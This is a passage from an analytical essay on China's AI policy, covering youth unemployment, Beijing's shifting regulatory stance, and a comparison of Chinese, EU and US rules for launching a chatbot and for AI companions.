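The second problem, raised in the March Chatham House comment, is that high-tech industries need a lot of capital and cannot absorb the number of graduates China produces each year. Kynge's favourite example of AI in manufacturing was Xiaomi's car factory in Beijing, where he said there are no people on the production line. If most new factories are like that, better training will help some graduates compete for jobs but will not create many more jobs.

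Yu takes this possibility more seriously in her December article than in her April answer. She doubts that new jobs can replace those lost in property, construction and services, and notes that the framework hardly explains where employment growth will come from. The framework relies mainly on investment in infrastructure, some of it now open to private companies. Yu says Beijing is avoiding Western-style tools such as consumer subsidies, but her claim is not quite right. Her colleague David Lubin described a subsidy for trading in old appliances that helped annual sales growth reach 53 per cent in May 2025. By December, sales were 19 per cent lower than a year earlier.

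China's official youth unemployment rate reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, after which the government stopped publishing it for several months. When publication resumed, the method left out students, so older and newer figures are not directly comparable. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the rate hit a record 18.9 per cent in August 2025 and was 16.9 per cent in March 2026. Part of that fall is probably seasonal, because new graduates start looking for work in the summer.

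AI did not start this crisis. Lawfare lists weak hiring by private companies and the property slump among the causes. Lubin, who warned that he could not remember the exact numbers, recalled data showing that the average starting salary of graduates from Tsinghua, one of China's best universities, fell from about $35,000 in 2019 to about $20,000 in 2023, before AI had much effect. Yu's emphasis on the end of the property and internet booms fits this timing better than an explanation based on AI alone.

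Yu also said that high unemployment has not caused more distress because of what she called the "Bank of Mum and Dad". People in their twenties are often only children, and their parents, now in their sixties, receive perhaps the most generous pensions of any Chinese generation. Many parents would rather support a child at home than see them suffer in a factory job.

Chinese families have less wealth to fall back on than they used to. Kynge said households felt that their biggest asset, the family home, had lost 40 to 60 per cent of its value over five or six years. In his August 2026 article, he also says that some 320 million people work in China's gig economy without employment protection or social welfare.

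In her December article, Yu warns that if the plan fails and hardship continues, inequality and young people's frustration could threaten the party's authority. In April she added that senior leaders grew up with hardship, whereas people born since the 1980s have known only a booming economy. If these younger people's opportunities shrink, she said, the party will need a new way to justify itself to them. But she thought that war in the Middle East had made self-reliance look sensible to many Chinese people, at least for now. Petrol prices had risen by about 10 per cent in China, she said, compared with an average of 25 per cent worldwide.

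### Growth, control and a possible backlash

Yu's account explains why Beijing has consistently wanted advanced technology, but it is less helpful on why regulators were strict in 2021 and more lenient in 2023. Singer and Sheehan attribute these swings to the leadership's confidence. They argue that Beijing relaxes control and uses technology to drive growth when it feels technologically weak, then tightens control again when it feels strong. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

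| Period | Beijing's view of its technology | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Measures against large technology companies; rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules on generative AI; economic planners gain influence |
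| Since early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek | Weak | AI Plus; rules on labelling AI content |

Singer and Sheehan say the current period is the first since 2017 in which technological confidence and the economy have pulled in opposite directions. The first period doesn't fit this claim well, because China was growing steadily then but still saw itself as behind in technology. Three completed periods are also a small basis for a general rule about Chinese politics. But their account explains the 2023 change well, and it helps explain some of what has happened since they wrote. Kynge's August article cites reports that government agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be allowed to download the companies' models. A more confident government might consider that kind of restriction.

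Their theory treats a weak economy as a reason to relax the rules. Yu and Kynge raise the problem that AI may itself make unemployment worse. A weak economy could then become a reason to restrict AI. Caixin Global's *China Must Look Beyond AI to Fix Its Deep Macroeconomic Flaws* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese business news service, already proposes a wider safety net for displaced workers and says Beijing should consider moderating technologies that threaten livelihoods.

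In April, Kynge saw no such restraint and said Beijing's attitude was still "let it rip", with full-speed adoption and an ambition to overtake the United States. But he thought 2026 could bring a jobs crunch for people aged 18 to 24, perhaps in August, and said there could even be a backlash against AI. This possible disruption led him to speculate about another intervention like the one against Ant Group. In August he wrote that job losses could be a "blind spot" for Beijing unless it adopted comprehensive national policies to offset them.

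The term "blind spot" may understate how worried officials already are. Thorbecke (2026), in *China Is Planning for AI's Job Shock. America Isn't*, sees this worry in court cases and policy signals, and argues that the government wants to avoid a political problem without slowing AI down. Yu's reading of the education chapter also suggests that policymakers see the danger.

More than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents think AI does more good than harm, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans, according to Stanford figures in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. This supports Yu's view that Chinese society readily accepts new technology, and it makes an early public backlash less likely. But the respondents were judging AI in general, so their answers are a poor guide to how they would react if they or their children lost a job to it.

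## How China's approach compares with the EU and the United States

Yu's direct comparisons with the West are about economic policy. In her December article, she says the 15th Five-Year Plan is "not being crafted to fit into western economic theories", and as part of the same argument she says Beijing avoids Western-style consumer subsidies. She also says that in pursuing self-reliance, Beijing is applying a lesson the United States learned in the 20th century, that no great power can safely depend on another's supply chain.

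In early 2026 Yu took part in a discussion of Chinese foreign policy, which Chatham House published as *What is China's Vision for a New World Order?* She said that China's growing emphasis on national security was "very similar" to that of the United States and the EU. She added that Xi Jinping also wants security to serve economic development, for example by protecting supply chains.

None of this concerns AI law, and Yu is not known to have compared AI laws. The comparison below comes from the laws and other analysts.

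### Launching the chatbot in the EU

Suppose the Shanghai company that took its chatbot through the Chinese system now offers it in Europe. The EU's AI Act applies even though the company is in China, because Article 2 covers anyone who puts an AI system or model on the EU market.

The EU's AI Act is a "horizontal" law, with one framework for AI across most industries. Haiqing Yu (2026), a different scholar from Yu Jie, notes in *China's Approach to AI* that many observers contrast it with China's "vertical" rules, which each deal with a particular technology. China has also considered a general law, which the State Council included in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. But Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, found that more pressing economic problems had taken priority over it.

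The company's language model counts as a general-purpose model. The company must document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The chatbot must tell users that they are dealing with AI. The company must put machine-readable marks in generated content, and deepfakes need a label.

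More duties apply if the model is among the most powerful, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the company must notify the Commission during development. The company must also assess and reduce the risk that the model helps people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that it escapes human control. It does not need the Commission's permission to launch the model.

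Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and order changes. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Chinese AI rules themselves set far lower fines.

The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and include the amendments of July 2026.

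| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbot disclosure and deepfake labels; enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for sexual deepfakes without consent and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks for systems already on the market before August |
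| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The EU postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national supervision were late and the burden on companies was heavier than expected, according to the preamble of the amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The delay makes little difference to an ordinary chatbot, but it would help the Shanghai company if it sold a version for recruiters.

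### Launching it in the United States

The United States has no general federal AI law, so the company would have to look first at state laws. California's are among the most important:

- SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a report when they release one, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.
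- SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio. It does not cover text.
- SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and lets people injured by a violation sue.

New York has passed its own law on frontier models, the RAISE Act.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Congress has been less willing to limit them. The Senate had earlier voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

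Three major bills on frontier AI were pending in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford found in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards; independent organisations check models |
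| MONITOR Act | Advanced models need approval before release; independent organisations check them |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Congress has been slow with less ambitious proposals too. In September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

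For now, the administration relies mostly on agreements with companies. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that in June the administration asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. A nonbinding accord with leading AI companies followed in September. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six of those companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The Shanghai company is not one of the six.

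It is unclear how voluntary the federal review is in practice. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) says the June order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. But Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Companies may find it hard to refuse an official request, even when the law allows them to.

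### The three systems on five points

| Point | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Security assessment and CAC approval in practice for chatbots that could influence opinion | Notification for the most powerful models; no approval | Voluntary federal review; published report under California law |
| Political content | Must uphold "Core Socialist Values" | No official ideology; bans on specific kinds of content | No official ideology; strong constitutional protection for speech |
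| Labelling | Visible labels and hidden marks | Chatbot disclosure, deepfake labels and machine-readable marks | No general federal duty; state laws such as SB 942 |
| Severe risks | No specific testing duty in the Interim Measures | Assessment and mitigation for the most powerful models | State reporting duties; nonbinding federal accord |
| Remedies for users | Complaints to companies and regulators; civil lawsuits | Complaints to regulators; compensation for breaches of data protection law | State enforcement; civil lawsuits |

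Regulators differ most in what they check before release. Chinese regulators focus mainly on what a chatbot might say to the public. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* found that companies faced lighter pre-release requirements for other risks. The Interim Measures prohibit discrimination, for example, but leave companies to audit their own systems for it. In the EU, the duty to notify regulators depends on how powerful the model is. A small chatbot that answers questions about Chinese history could therefore need the CAC's approval in China but not require notification in the EU.

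The EU also restricts content, but its new bans are much narrower than China's political duties. The ban on sexual deepfakes covers realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, and excludes cartoonish images. The amending law includes a justification for this limit on free expression. China's "Core Socialist Values" standard is broader, and companies have to guess where its limits are. The AI Act does not require chatbots to support the government's ideology, though some European countries ban certain political speech, such as Holocaust denial, and those laws can apply to AI-generated text.

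The three systems are most alike in labelling, because all have rules meant to help people recognise synthetic media. In China, real-name registration also makes synthetic content easier to trace to a person.

The EU has the clearest binding duties on severe risks. China has technical guidelines on AI safety, but Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe them as nonbinding. At the April 2026 event in London, an audience member asked whether China had a case like that of Anthropic, the American AI company, which held back a model because it was so powerful. James Kynge could not think of one, according to Chatham House's *Same engine, new fuel*, and Yu did not address the question. This is weak evidence about Chinese practice, since a company could delay a model without announcing it.

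Users have some remedies in all three places. In the EU, they can report a suspected breach through the AI Office's complaint tool, but a complaint does not itself bring compensation. California's SB 243 gives injured users of companion chatbots a specific right to sue. Chinese users can sue companies too, and a Beijing court has ruled on copyright in an AI-generated image. Suing the regulator is much harder. Under China's Administrative Litigation Law, people can challenge specific official decisions, but courts cannot strike down departmental rules such as the Interim Measures.

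### AI companions in China and the EU

China and the EU both worry that people, especially children, will become emotionally dependent on AI companions. China responded with dedicated rules, while the EU has so far relied on several general laws. Roeingh (2026), a legal trainee at the European Commission's AI Office writing in a personal capacity, compares the two approaches in *Love, Simulated* and argues that the EU's laws leave large gaps.

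Article 8 of the Chinese rules bans AI companions from excessively pandering to users and inducing emotional dependence. Regulators can object to the way a companion behaves without proving that it seriously harmed someone. The EU AI Act bans manipulation only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, which is difficult to show when dependence develops over months of friendly conversation. The EU's duties on severe risks rarely apply to companions, because most of them use smaller models.

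Italy's data protection authority nevertheless fined the operator of Replika, a companion app, €5 million in April 2025 for an inadequate privacy notice and a lack of effective age checks. Roeingh treats companies' withdrawal of companion features in China in July 2026 as enforcement. No penalty was reported, however, so the withdrawal is better evidence that the companies took the rules seriously than that regulators enforced them.

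Companion services continued after the withdrawals, and ByteDance let Doubao users move their data to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Maoxiang's privacy policy said only that it "may" verify a user's age, so China's strict ban on virtual partners for minors could be easy to evade.

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would narrow the gap. Companions would have to avoid simulating relationships likely to make minors emotionally dependent, and by default could not use a minor's earlier conversations in later ones. Children under 13 could get access only through parental controls. The proposal focuses on minors, whereas China's rules also protect adults and include specific duties towards older people.

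### What Beijing's priorities explain

Yu's emphasis on security helps explain why China regulates AI so closely. At the early 2026 event, Kynge said that Beijing classifies 16 ministries and agencies, including the CAC, as national security bodies. But Yu said that the United States and the EU now put a similar emphasis on security, so a general concern with security cannot explain why Chinese regulators check a chatbot's political answers while American officials are more interested in whether it can help hackers. They differ because Beijing also treats challenges to the party's ideology as a security threat. Yu's 2023 remark about "socialist values" comes closest to explaining this difference.

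Her emphasis on industry explains why China softened its generative AI rules and put off a general AI law. It is less useful for explaining how China differs from the EU and the United States, because all three governments want a strong AI industry. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI partly to reduce the burden on companies, and the White House prefers agreements with AI companies to regulation. Beijing differs more in how actively it directs the industry. *China's AI Policies* (2026), a draft survey, draws the same contrast with the United States.

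Stability is harder to apply because Yu uses the word in more than one way. In the early 2026 discussion she meant stable relations with China's 14 neighbours, but in her December article she meant social stability, which she connected with jobs and a fairer distribution of wealth. The second meaning fits the protections for delivery workers and perhaps the rules on AI companions. Some observers link the companion rules to Beijing's worries about the falling birth rate, but Yu has not made that connection.

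She says much less about why the regulator faces so few outside checks. In the EU, a company can ask independent courts to overturn a Commission fine. In the United States, companies and users can challenge government decisions in court, and journalists can investigate the officials who made them. Chinese courts answer to the party, which also controls the news media. The magazine article about delivery riders shows that Chinese journalists can sometimes expose abuses by companies, but exposing those by the CAC would be far riskier.

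Joseph Torigian, a historian of the Communist Party who spoke alongside Yu in early 2026, said Xi sees constitutionalism and the rule of law as ways for special interests to dominate a country. Strong courts would also limit the party's power, so Beijing has little reason to create them, however much it wants a successful AI industry. Yu's observation that the party and government increasingly overlap is consistent with this, but she has not applied it to courts or the press in her known comments on AI.

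China's AI rules matter despite the lack of outside checks, because companies have to change their products to comply. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned against dismissing the rules just because the party can disregard them. But a user who suspects that officials have misused chatbot data collected during an inspection has no independent regulator to turn to.
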